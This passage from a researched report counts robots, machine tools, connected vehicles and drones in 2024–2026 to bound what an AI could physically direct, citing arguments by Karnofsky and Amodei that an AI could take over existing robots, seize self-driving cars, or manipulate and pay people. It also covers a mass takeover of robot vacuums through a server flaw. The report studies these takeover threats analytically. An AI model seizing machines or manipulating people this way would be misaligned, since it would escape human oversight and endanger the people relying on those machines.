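# Robots, automated factories, vehicles and drones that AI could direct, 2024–2026

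## What counts as a machine an AI could direct

Large numbers of machines in factories, warehouses, mines and armies, and on farms and roads, move on command from software. They include robot arms that weld car bodies, carts that carry warehouse shelves, driverless taxis, machine tools, tractors and drones. Many run fixed programs or follow a person at the controls, without an AI model. But a computer already sends the movement commands, so an AI system with access to that computer could in principle send them instead.

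The number of such machines and the work they can do bear on an old dispute over whether an advanced AI in a data centre could gain much power over the physical world without people doing physical work for it. Holden Karnofsky made an early case that AI could gain such power in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer can do, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He answers the objection that these AIs would have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies, make money, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He also expects people to choose to put AIs in charge of many cars, robots and perhaps military drones, though he doesn't think the danger depends on this.

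Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, addresses the same objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that AI could take over, but replies that AI could seize existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. In a note, he adds that it could also manipulate people or pay them.

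Neither of them counts the machines. A count can't settle the dispute, since an AI could hire people to do physical work, but it can help bound what an AI could do with machines alone. If today's robots, cars and drones can do only a small fraction of the physical work that people do, then an AI that lost people's cooperation would be limited to that fraction until it had built more machines.

### The vocabulary

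An actuator is a part that turns a signal into physical movement, such as a motor, valve or gripper. Most of the other definitions here come from the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, ISO (2021). A draft revision, ISO (2025), leaves the core definitions almost unchanged. The vocabulary defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that has actuators and "a degree of autonomy", and that moves around, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses.

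An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes (roughly, joints or directions of movement) that is used in industrial automation. A press that only ever makes the same stroke doesn't qualify, whatever its size, because it isn't multipurpose. A service robot does useful tasks for people or organisations outside industrial automation, such as cleaning floors or inspecting pipes. ISO classifies medical robots separately.

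Automation and autonomy are different but easy to confuse. In what ISO calls automatic mode, a robot executes tasks that someone has programmed, while in autonomous mode it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention, which may mean working out its own movements. Many factory arms need only the automatic mode.

Teleoperation means that a person controls a machine's motion in real time from a distance, as in bomb disposal or underwater inspection. This report does not exclude machines for having low autonomy, because a machine that already receives every movement command from a distant operator is easy for software to direct, provided the software is good enough to do the operator's job. ISO classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot because it lacks some of a robot's defining features. That distinction is reasonable in a robotics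 vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI could direct the machine.

In remote assistance, a person answers an autonomous machine's queries or approves its plan but doesn't steer it. SAE International (2021), the engineering body behind the numbered levels of driving automation, uses the example of a passing manoeuvre to distinguish this from remote driving. A remote person who performs the manoeuvre is driving remotely, while one who sends instructions and lets the vehicle make the manoeuvre on its own is providing remote assistance.

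The British standards body BSI (2023) likewise excludes driving and urgent safety interventions from remote assistance, but it lets the assistant give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks". An assistant who doesn't steer can therefore still decide what the vehicle does next, and an AI in the same role could too. An assistant who can send a new destination at any time has more control than one who can only reply to the vehicle's requests. In the best practice published by the industry consortium AVSC (2023), the vehicle makes the request, when it meets conditions beyond what its designers planned for.

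Drive-by-wire is steering, braking or acceleration by electronic command. *Introduction to Self-Driving Vehicle Technology* (Sjafrie, 2019) treats all three as a minimum for a car driven by software. In such a car, control units read commands from the internal data network and operate the steering, brakes and throttle. Some writers use the term for an electronic throttle alone, so a computer may not be able to steer a car described as "drive-by-wire".

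### Stock and flow

Robot statistics include both stocks and flows. The operational stock is the number of machines in use at a given date. The flows are installations, which are the machines that firms put to work over a period, and shipments, which are the machines sent to buyers over a period. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, gives a figure of 542,000 industrial robots for 2024, which is the number installed that year.

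The flow is also the firmer number. The International Federation of Robotics collects its installation data from nearly all suppliers, directly or through national associations, but it can only estimate the stock at year-end. The arithmetic is simple enough:

stock this year = stock last year + installations − retirements

Scrapped robots are hard to count because suppliers know what they sold but mostly don't know what their customers have scrapped. An estimate of the stock therefore has to assume a working life for each robot. If factories installed a steady 500,000 robots a year, for example, the stock would settle at 5 million if each robot lasted ten years and at 7.5 million if each lasted fifteen.

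The example also shows that a stock can keep growing for years while the flow stays flat. Something similar has been happening with industrial robots, whose annual installations have exceeded 500,000 for four years in a row.

### Four conditions

A machine counts as one that an AI could direct if it meets all of these:

1. Software can move it. Its actuators obey electronic commands, and nobody needs a hand on a lever or pedal.
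2. A network reaches it, so that commands can come from somewhere else.
3. It can take on new tasks without a rebuild.
4. It runs without a person beside it to steer, feed or restart it while it works.

The third condition has a technical side. ISO distinguishes a robot's task program, which defines a particular job, from its control program, which determines what the robot can do and which normally only the manufacturer can modify. Ordinary access is to the task program. An over-the-air update, which is new software delivered over a network, may also modify the control program, allowing the maker to change what the machine can do.

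Four familiar machines show how the conditions work.

| Machine | Software moves it | Network reaches it | New tasks | No person beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged welding arm, no internet link | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, while it welds |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Parked car with software updates | In part | Yes | Few | No |
| Hand-flown drone | Yes | Only the pilot's radio | Yes | No |

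The welding arm fails only because its controller isn't connected to a network, and an AI could still reach it indirectly. Many programmers write a robot's task on a separate computer and load it into the controller later, which ISO calls off-line programming. If that computer is online, an AI could write or alter the program, and a technician could unknowingly carry it to the controller on a memory stick. This is slow and gives the AI no control from moment to moment, so the arm stays outside the count. That may soon change, because a cable to connect the arm is cheap and Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists the merging of factory control systems with ordinary data networks among the year's main developments.

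ISO describes a safeguard called "single point of control", under which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. If a technician has switched an arm to its hand-held pendant in this way, commands sent over the network can't move it, even if the arm is still connected.

The vacuum cleaner is the only one of the four that passes, and it is also the least useful. An AI could send it to another room or have it look around, but could do little else with it. A count of units that gave a vacuum cleaner the same weight as a welding arm would be a poor measure of physical power.

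Whether the car counts depends largely on the model. It has a permanent data connection, and its brakes and throttle may well accept electronic commands, but it lacks a system that can drive it. Under a European Union regulation, driver assistance supports a driver and doesn't replace one, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. Without such a system, the car needs a person in the driver's seat and fails the fourth condition. If its sensors and actuators are already good enough, though, it lacks only the software, which the maker could send remotely to every car of that model.

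A drone flown from a handset is hard to classify. Its onboard computer already turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds, so software controls how it moves, and it can fly any route within range. But it takes its commands by radio from the handset, and a person launches it, flies it and changes the battery. Somebody could connect the handset to a computer in an afternoon, which would meet the second condition, but a person would still have to change the battery. Drones like this are common in war as well as in parks. Amodei notes that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine in early 2026 were not fully autonomous.

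Records of near misses like the arm and the drone should include which condition each one fails, because the cost of fixing them ranges from the price of a modem to the price of a new machine.

### Technical reach, authorisation and takeover

"Could direct" may mean three things when said of an AI and a machine. Technical reach means that a command sent through an existing channel would move the machine or change its task. Authorisation means that the owner and the law allow an AI to send such commands now. Takeover means that a person or program gets control without permission.

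An AI may be technically able to direct a machine without being authorised to do so. DGITM (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, describes rules that require the remote operator of an automated vehicle to be an authorised person with a driving licence for that class of vehicle. A program can't hold that licence, even though it could send the same instructions over the same connection.

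A dispute over buses in Oslo shows how reach and authorisation can be confused. Ruter, the city's transport operator, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could interfere, and published the results in late October 2025 (Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*). One was a three-year-old Dutch VDL, which had no over-the-air updates. The other was a new Chinese Yutong, whose maker could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop or disable the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, and Ruter could cut the bus off fairly easily because it had only one route to the outside.

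Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the bus's data unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates require the operator's explicit approval.

The two accounts conflict over how far the maker's access goes, but they also address partly different questions. Ruter claimed only that Yutong could stop the bus, not drive it. Yutong's point about approval concerns authorisation, which doesn't show what the wiring would allow. Ruter tested the bus, so its finding about the power supply is stronger evidence than a denial through the press. Even so, a bus that an outsider can stop but not drive adds nothing to the work an AI could direct. Stopping it takes transport away from people, which is different from directing work and much easier.

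A flaw in one central system can let someone take over many machines without attacking each one. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the device communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved his ownership. Because of a flaw in DJI's system, the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He could open their cameras and microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead of using it.

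Governments have begun to regulate against the takeover of vehicles through their suppliers. In a January 2025 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treated connectivity and self-driving software from firms with close enough ties to China or Russia as an unacceptable risk, partly because malicious access could let an adversary "remotely manipulate vehicles". As issued, the rule covered only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it would not have applied to a city bus like the one in Oslo.

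Arguments about AI power involve both authorisation and takeover. Karnofsky's default scenario relies mostly on authorisation, with people handing over cars and robots because it is profitable. Amodei's remark about seizing self-driving cars describes takeover. Sales figures and laws are evidence about authorisation, and security tests are evidence about takeover. Only the number of machines within technical reach can be estimated, even roughly. The number authorised is smaller and can change with a contract or a setting. The number open to takeover depends on undiscovered flaws.

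### Five questions for every fleet

The same five questions apply to each kind of machine, from factory arms to military drones.

A count of machines should give the number in existence on a stated date. Where only sales figures exist, that number has to be estimated from sales and a stated working life.

A count of machines should also consider the work they do, since otherwise a robot vacuum cleaner counts as much as a machine that does far more. A common unit such as the worker-equivalent, the number of full-time workers who would produce the same output, makes different machines comparable but requires some very strong assumptions.

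The fourth condition rules out only the person beside the machine. The machine may still need people to handle its requests for help from an office, load its parts, charge it or repair it. A fleet that would stop within a day without those people gives an AI much less independence than you would expect from its size.

A group of machines may take commands from one owner on site, from thousands of separate owners, or from a manufacturer with a channel to every unit it ever sold. This matters because an AI with access to one login could direct ten thousand machines if they all shared it, but only one if each had its own.

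The useful measure of how fast a fleet grows is its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, this is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A fleet growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in a little over seven years, and one growing at 40 per cent doubles in about two.

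## Industrial robots in factories

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*, puts the year's installations at 603,000, including 354,000 (59 per cent) in China. For 2024, Müller (2025), in the IFR's yearbook *World Robotics 2025*, reports 4,663,698 robots in use and 542,076 installations.

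Installations rose 11 per cent in 2025 after staying roughly flat since 2022, and nearly all of the rise happened in China. Outside China, factories installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and about 249,000 in 2025. American, Indian and Brazilian factories bought more than the year before, while those in Japan, Germany, Italy, Spain and Mexico bought fewer.

The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its previous forecast was too low. In 2025 Müller expected 575,000 installations that year and thought China could achieve growth of about 10 per cent, but actual growth there was 20 per cent. The 2026 forecast may also be too low, because Chinese output of industrial robots rose 29.1 per cent in the first three quarters, according to *중국, 올해 1~3분기 산업용 로봇 생산량 전년 동기 대비 29.1% 증가* (2026), a report by China's international broadcaster, CRI. Output includes exports and unsold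 robots, so it isn't a direct measure of installations.

### How the IFR estimates the stock

Müller explains that the IFR assumes every robot works for 12 years and then leaves service at once, so its stock figure is the sum of the last 12 years' installations. Japan is the exception, since the Japanese robot association reports its own stock figure. The step from 2024 to 2025 looks like this:

4.66 million in use + 0.60 million installed − 0.18 million retired = 5.08 million in use

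The 5.08 million figure is the 2024 stock plus 9 per cent, and retirements are calculated as installations minus that increase. Because the IFR rounds its growth rate, retirements could be between about 160,000 and 205,000. Under the 12-year rule, the robots counted as retired are mostly those that factories installed in 2013, and some are surely still in use.

A different working life gives a different total:

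| Assumed working life | Robots in use, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 years | about 4.6 million |
| 12 years (IFR) | about 5.1 million |
| 15 years | about 5.6 million |

The ten-year total adds up installations from 2016 to 2025. The fifteen-year total also includes estimates for 2011 to 2013. Changes in the robot stock imply about 160,000 installations in 2012 and 180,000 in 2013, and the estimate for 2011 assumes that it was similar to 2012.

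Evidence on how long industrial robots last is limited and mixed. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that 12 years was a conservative estimate and that 15 might be closer. But that study is old, and Müller expects recent low-cost robots to last less than five years. Tax rules in Germany and the United States depreciate robots over five or six years, which probably understates their working life because owners can refurbish them. Even if robots lasted only five years, the nearly 2.8 million installed since 2021 would still be in use.

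By the same arithmetic, the stock will reach roughly 5.5 million at the end of 2026 if factories install the 655,000 robots that the IFR forecasts and retire the 210,000 to 220,000 installed in 2014. Retirements will then climb quickly, because installations nearly doubled between 2014 and 2018. If installations rise steadily to the forecast 806,000 in 2029, the stock will be a little below 7 million at the end of that year, and its annual growth will have slowed to between 6 and 7 per cent.

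The IFR's definition of a robot is another source of error. It excludes equipment that belongs to one special machine and is run by that machine's controller, such as many machine-tool loaders and the machines that place components on circuit boards. It also excludes automated storage systems. Computers control all of these, so the 5 million figure understates the number of software-driven machines in factories. However, adding the IFR's totals for industrial and service robots would count some machines twice. An industrial arm that works as a bartender is included in both totals, and when an arm rides on a wheeled platform, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

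### Where the robots are

The five countries with the most industrial robots have about three quarters of the world's stock. The 2024 figures below for the United States, South Korea and Germany are calculated from each country's percentage share in Scheuter's *Foreword* to the yearbook (2025).

| Country | In use, end of 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
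| China | 2,027,000 | 354,000 | 193 |
| Japan | 451,000 | 36,200 | 452 |
| United States | about 392,000 | 38,500 | 323 |
| South Korea | about 392,000 | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | about 280,000 | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | 4,664,000 | 603,000 | 152 |

China installed more than nine times as many industrial robots in 2025 as the United States, which overtook Japan that year to become the second-largest market. Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots China installed, or 55 per cent, down from 57 per cent in 2024. Foreign suppliers grew faster, by 27 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029.

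The last column of the table is robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. It corrects for the size of a country's industry but depends heavily on how well statisticians count the workers. For 2024, Scheuter gave China a density of 567, ahead of Germany and Japan. The IFR then cut this to 166, which put China 22nd in the world, according to its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. The number of robots had not changed, but the IFR had adopted new labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Dividing the robot stock by each density implies a manufacturing workforce of about 36 million under the old data and about 122 million under the new. The world average for 2024 fell from 177 to 132 for the same reason. Claims that Chinese industry is more automated than German industry are often based on the old figure.

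The densities for 2025 come from the November 2026 release in IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) and from a fuller account in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. *La densidad de robots* reports that the Chinese figure now uses employment data from the national economic census. South Korea still has the highest density, though it is about an eighth lower than the 1,220 the IFR gave for 2024. The country added 30,000 new robots in the year, so its stock is unlikely to have shrunk that much, and its labour data probably changed too.

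The world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers is equivalent to one robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has one for every nine. People still far outnumber robots in most of the world's factories, though these ratios don't measure how much each robot produces compared with a worker.

### What work they do

Makers of electrical and electronic goods installed 128,899 robots in 2024, slightly more than the car industry's 126,088. Metal and machinery firms followed with 88,777, then plastics and chemicals with 26,491 and food with 20,792, according to Müller. The IFR doesn't know the customer's industry for another 73,277, or 14 per cent. The whole market used to follow the car industry's purchases, but electronics firms have since taken and lost first place several times.

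China's robots went to the same three sectors in 2025: 96,400 to electronics, 78,900 to cars and 78,700 to metal and machinery. Demand from other sectors can be erratic. Popa reports that Chinese food and drink makers installed 37 per cent fewer robots in 2025, after an 86 per cent increase the year before. In the United States, the car industry is still the largest buyer, with 13,500 of about 38,000 installations, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

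The IFR classifies industrial robots by the task they do as well as by industry, but its public releases give totals only by country and sector. Handling robots carry or hold parts for some other process. They load presses, take plastic parts out of moulds, fill boxes or stack pallets. Welding robots join metal with an arc, a spot gun or a laser. Dispensing robots apply paint, glue or sealant, and processing robots cut, grind or polish. Assembly robots do jobs such as driving screws and riveting. Robots that move silicon wafers in the clean rooms of semiconductor plants have a separate class.

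A robot's class affects what else an AI could use it for. A handling robot can in principle move almost anything its gripper can hold and its motors can lift, but a painting robot can do little besides spray until somebody changes its tool.

### How a robot gets its task

A new robot arm comes with a controller (a computer and the electronics that power the motors), but often without a gripper or other tool at the end of the arm. Under the ISO definitions that the IFR follows, this tool isn't part of the manipulator. The buyer has to add it, along with everything else the job requires. This work is often done by a system integrator, a firm that builds complete installations from robots and other equipment.

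To set up an arm that loads metal castings into a machine tool, an integrator bolts the arm to the floor, fits a gripper whose fingers match the casting, and installs a feeder that presents every casting in the same place and at the same angle. The feeder is necessary because an arm without a camera can't detect where the casting is. It goes to a stored position and closes its gripper there. If the casting is two centimetres to the left, the arm will miss it or crash into it.

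A programmer then picks up the teach pendant, a hand-held unit with a screen, movement keys and an emergency stop button. The programmer moves the arm slowly to each position, stores it, and adds instructions between positions, such as to move in a straight line, close the gripper, or wait for the machine tool's signal that its door is open. Together, these make up the task program, which the controller repeats, perhaps for years. A fence surrounds the cell, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when the gate opens.

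If the factory wants the arm to load a different casting, anyone with access to the controller could change the stored positions remotely. But the old fingers may not grip the new part, and the feeder may jam or present it the wrong way up. Someone has to go into the cell to fit new fingers, adjust the feeder and run the arm slowly through its new movements. If the change affects the arm's reach or how it holds a heavy part, someone also has to recheck the safety arrangements.

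An industrial robot is by definition reprogrammable and multipurpose. Müller interprets "reprogrammable" to mean that a user can change the robot's motions without altering its mechanics, and "multipurpose" to mean that a user can adapt it to another application with physical alteration. An arm can therefore meet the definition and still need physical changes for every new kind of job. It meets the requirement to take on new tasks without a rebuild only when those tasks suit its existing tool, fixtures and feeders.

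That range is narrower for some jobs than for others. A spot-welding gun works on many shapes of sheet metal, so moving the welds on a car door may only require a program change, but the clamps that hold the door are usually specific to it. A palletising robot with a suction gripper can switch to another box size fairly easily, as long as the boxes still arrive on the same conveyor.

With off-line programming, an engineer can write the new program in an office and test it on a simulated model of the cell. A technician may still have to correct positions on site, because the real cell rarely matches the model to the millimetre. A photograph by the robot maker Yaskawa in the IFR's press collection shows this use of the pendant, which the caption calls "touch up of previously made offline programs".

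The need for skilled people limits how fast robots spread. Müller writes that robot users need engineering skills in areas such as machine vision and process design, that a lack of these skills often keeps smaller firms from buying robots, and that integrators are "quite often the bottleneck". An AI trying to move a million robot arms to new work would face the same shortage unless it could do without integrators.

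### Collaborative robots and AI-assisted programming

Collaborative robots, or cobots, limit their speed and force and stop when they touch something unexpected, so they can often work near people without a fence, if a risk assessment allows it. Workers can program many cobots by guiding the arm through the movement by hand instead of entering positions on a pendant. Robot makers also offer online libraries of ready-made programs for common jobs. Müller concludes that these tools may make the integrator unnecessary for simple tasks in simple surroundings. One example in the IFR's press collection is Shun Fu Enterprise, a two-person family welding firm that uses a cobot to keep up with its orders.

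Programming an arm by guiding it by hand saves the factory an engineer's fee, but it requires a person at the robot, so software can't use this method to set a new task remotely. The safety limits also tend to make cobots slower and weaker than caged arms, so they are a poor replacement for the robots that weld car bodies or lift engine blocks.

Machine vision is more useful to a remote AI because it can replace part of the feeder. With a camera and a trained model, an arm can find parts jumbled in a box and work out how to grip them, as the robot maker KUKA demonstrates in the same collection. The factory can then bring in a new part without building a tray for it, though the gripper still has to suit the part. A person still has to mount the camera and calibrate it to the arm.

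AI models can also help write the task program. This is probably the easiest part of the job for them to take over, since the program is code and an engineer can test it in simulation. IFR says that easier programming and system integration are reducing the cost of deploying robots, and that advances in AI, vision and sensing are expanding what robots can do. It doesn't give a figure for the hours or money saved. It also has an interest in the claim, because its members include robot makers and its president, Jane Heffner, is a vice president at Teradyne Robotics.

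Sales figures so far offer little evidence that AI has made robots much cheaper to set up. If it had, smaller firms in rich countries, where labour is expensive, would probably be buying many more of them, but installations outside China hardly grew in 2025. A weak economy may have hidden some improvement, and the data end before the much stronger AI models of 2026, so the figures are better evidence about the installed fleet than about what is now possible. Makers of humanoids hope that a general-purpose body will avoid retooling altogether, but IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes that humanoids will have to match conventional automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs.

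### Age and network connections

If the 12-year rule is right, the average robot was about five years old at the end of 2025, and a little over half of the stock dated from 2021 or later. These age estimates depend on that rule, which excludes every older robot from the count. If many robots run for 15 or 20 years, as their owners have good reason to let them, the real fleet is larger and older.

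The age of the fleet is an unreliable guide to how many robots are on a network, because each factory decides whether to connect its robots. Recent controllers are generally easier to connect, but a cautious owner may keep a new arm offline, while another may link a ten-year-old arm to the plant's network through the computer that coordinates the cell. The IFR classifies robots by type, country, industry and application, but not by whether they are connected, so its statistics don't show the number either.

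Even a connected arm may be reachable only from inside its own plant. The plant's engineers, or the integrator who built the cell, can change its program, while the maker may have no access at all. Makers don't always know where their robots are, since Müller warns that a reseller or integrator may export a robot without the producer's knowledge, which distorts the statistics by country. A maker with a live link to every arm it had sold could look up the location. An AI that broke into one maker's servers would therefore not automatically control all of that maker's robots, and might have to break into thousands of factories separately.

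Once an arm has its program, tool and parts, it can repeat its cycle with nobody beside it, and some factories run robots overnight with no staff on the floor. In that narrow sense, much of the fleet already works without people. The 5 million figure is still only an upper limit on how many IFR-counted robots an AI could direct over a network, and the published statistics don't provide a tighter one.

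## Machine tools, 3D printers and factories that run unattended

Robot arms mostly move, join or coat parts that other machines made, and many of those machines also run on software. Machine tools cut or form metal. In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a computer moves the cutter and the workpiece along a programmed path. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter, while a mill spins the cutter and drives it through the workpiece. The Japanese firm FANUC (2026), which makes robots and machine-tool controllers, promotes five-axis machining for complicated parts such as moulds. The controller moves the machine in five ways at once, so the cutter can approach the metal from almost any side.

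An industrial 3D printer builds a part in layers. In a common type of metal printer, a blade spreads a thin layer of powder, a laser melts the areas that belong to the part, and the platform drops slightly for the next layer.

CNC machines and 3D printers can make many different things because the program sets the shape. A stamping press needs a die made for one shape, but a CNC mill with a rack of standard cutters can make a bracket in the morning and a pump housing in the afternoon. This lets CNC machines and printers take on new tasks more easily than most robot arms do. The main limits are the size of the machine, the material and the precision required. Running unattended is harder for these machines than changing tasks.

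### One part, from file to finished piece

Suppose a workshop has to make a fist-sized aluminium housing for a robot arm joint on an ordinary CNC mill.

1. An engineer draws the housing in design software. The file contains its shape and tolerances but no instructions for cutting it.
2. A programmer chooses the cutters, speeds and order of cuts, and software turns these into machine movements.
3. A worker saws a block from an aluminium bar and carries it to the mill.
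4. The worker wipes the vice clean and clamps the block. If the grip is too loose, the cutter can tear the block out, and if it's too tight, a thin wall may bend and spring out of shape later.
5. The worker loads the cutters into the mill's magazine and measures them. The mill swaps cutters by itself during the job, but somebody has to replace worn or broken ones.
6. The worker runs the first piece slowly, ready to press stop, because a mistake in the program can drive the cutter into the vice.
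7. The mill cuts the metal alone. Coolant washes away most of the chips (metal shavings), but long ones can wrap around the cutter, and the worker has to clear them.
8. The worker turns the housing over and clamps it again so that the mill can cut the underside. A five-axis machine avoids some of these turns.
9. The worker measures the housing, especially the hole that will hold a bearing, and corrects the settings if the cutter has worn.
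10. The worker removes sharp edges and washes the housing.

An AI could do the first two steps on a computer. The other eight involve a person, though the seventh does so only when something goes wrong. If the workshop makes a hundred housings, it does the programming and the trial run once but repeats the clamping, turning and finishing for each one.

Machines can do much of the repeated work. FANUC's own plants use an automated warehouse to supply workpieces to the machining cells, where robots load and unload them. Other robots there remove rough edges from castings and measure pressed parts. But, as in other robot cells, the grippers and clamps suit only certain parts. A CNC workshop can make almost anything and can run for long periods without people, but doing both at once is much harder.

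Printing the housing would eliminate the cutters and the vice, but a worker would still have to load the powder, dig out the finished part, saw it off its base plate and heat-treat it. The bearing hole would probably still need a pass on a CNC machine, because printed metal is usually too rough for a close fit.

### How many there are

There seems to be no current count of the world's machine tools. The best international figures are for the value of annual production. Those below come from *Market Report 2025* (2026) by VDW, the German machine tool builders' association, and exclude parts and accessories.

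| Country | Output in 2025, € billion | Cutting machines | Forming machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.2 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Japan | 7.6 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| United States | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Italy | 5.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| World | 76.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 |

China's factories made about 870,000 metal-cutting machine tools in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. This figure excludes firms with revenue below 20 million yuan and counts CNC and manual machines together. *我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望*, a review of China's machine tool and robot industries by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds 179,000 forming machines. It puts the growth in cutting machines at 24.9 per cent, while the bureau puts it at 9.7 per cent. The bureau's figure is probably the better guide, because it adjusts for changes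 in which firms are surveyed.

The machines China produced were worth an average of about €26,000 each, based on the total value of its output divided by the number of units. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different bodies, but it suggests that a large share of the machines are small or simple.

The number of machine tools in use worldwide can be estimated only very loosely. VDW's yearly production figures add up to about €1.1 trillion for 2011 to 2025. If machine tools last 15 years, about 42 million are in use at an average price of €26,000, or about 7 million at €150,000. The higher price is a guess, and neither estimate adjusts for inflation or separates CNC machines from manual ones. Both estimates exceed the 5 million industrial robots in use, but the number of CNC machines alone could be above or below 5 million.

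Official counts can be badly wrong too. Eurostat reported that nearly 600,000 metalworking machine tools were produced in 2009, but a 2012 study for the European Commission concluded that 216,000 was much more likely. An older paper from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, estimates that the United States had 3,353,000 metalworking machine tools, probably around 1970. It also notes that one simple numerically controlled drilling machine often replaced two or more ordinary drill presses. A country's stock of machine tools can therefore shrink while its capacity to make parts grows.

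The value of world machine tool output fell 2.8 per cent in euros in 2025 but rose 1 per cent in dollars. 2026 looks better. German orders rose 14 per cent in the first half (VDW, 2026), and Japan's builders expect their orders to grow 6 per cent over the full year (M Report, *Machine Tool Market to Grow 6% in 2026, Reaching 1.7 Trillion Yen*, 2026).

These production figures don't show how many machines are on a network. Chen and colleagues describe the Chinese industry as moving quickly from digital machines to smart, connected ones, which suggests that many older machines are still offline. An AI could write the program for an offline machine but couldn't start the cut. Manufacturers are starting to connect AI models to the machines' controllers. FANUC listed an interface for "CNC and generative AI collaboration" among the exhibits for its May 2026 show.

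The main market reports on industrial 3D printers give sales and growth rates, not the number in use. The whole 3D printing industry had revenue of $24.2 billion in 2025, according to ASTM (2026), the standards body behind the yearly Wohlers Report. Machine sales and servicing made up 26 per cent of that, or about $6.3 billion, and firms that print parts for others took 48 per cent. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that machine sales grew by 3.6 per cent while printing services grew by 15.5 per cent, because companies are using their existing printers more or outsourcing the work. The amount of printing is probably growing faster than the number of industrial printers.

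Cheap printers are a separate market from industrial ones. Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry* cites estimates by the research firm Ampower of over 30 per cent growth for desktop plastic printers under €10,000, against 6 to 8 per cent for industrial systems. 3D Printing Industry also reports that shipments of printers below $2,500 surged while midrange shipments fell. A count of all printers would therefore consist mostly of small machines that can't make metal parts.

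### Who works in an unattended factory

An unattended factory, also called lights-out or dark, runs for hours or days with no staff on the floor. Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is a well-known example, but its automation has been overstated. When it opened in 2024, New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines and that the factory was "100% automated". In a photo caption, the article claimed only that all the key manufacturing processes were automated. TechSpot noticed a handful of people in a control room in Xiaomi's launch video.

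Two reporters who visited Xiaomi's Beijing factory in 2026 found many people working there. In *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, Zhakiyanova (2026) describes bright, white halls and about 220 people who oversaw a 310-metre line, inspected phones and stepped in when something went wrong. Xiaomi now puts the automation rate at 81 per cent. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt describes people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope.

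The visits are good evidence that people do hands-on work there, but the staffing figures seem to come from Xiaomi, which invited Schmidt and banned photography. Xiaomi says its line makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees, while a conventional line makes 300 an hour with 450. If both staffing figures count the people on one shift, Xiaomi's line still needs 22 minutes of human labour per phone, compared with 90 on the conventional line.

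The figure of 220 also doesn't appear to cover the whole plant's staff. A line making 600 phones an hour would produce about 5.3 million a year if it never stopped, and Xiaomi puts the plant's annual output at more than 10 million. The plant would therefore need at least two such lines, and SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that it has eleven. If each line needed 220 people, all eleven would need about 2,400.

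FANUC has a better claim to unattended production and a much longer history of it. *Direct input and output system*, a journal report, describes a FANUC system designed to manufacture for 720 hours (30 days) without staff. Because the account comes from an interview with Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, who created the system that moved materials around the plant, it doesn't establish how often the plant ran for the full 30 days.

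FANUC now states a more modest goal, which is to run equipment for long hours "with minimal staff" in a building it renewed in 2022. It doesn't define "minimal", and only an outside headcount could show how close the building comes to running unattended. The statement covers only that building, which has cutting and welding equipment, and doesn't include staffing for assembly, maintenance or shipping elsewhere on the site.

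### Can a factory make copies of itself?

FANUC also uses its own robots to build robots, controllers and machine tools, which makes it the natural test of whether machines could make more machines. FANUC says its headquarters site has factories that assemble robots, servo motors (motors that move to an exact position) and CNC controllers, and others for machining, pressing, die casting and painting.

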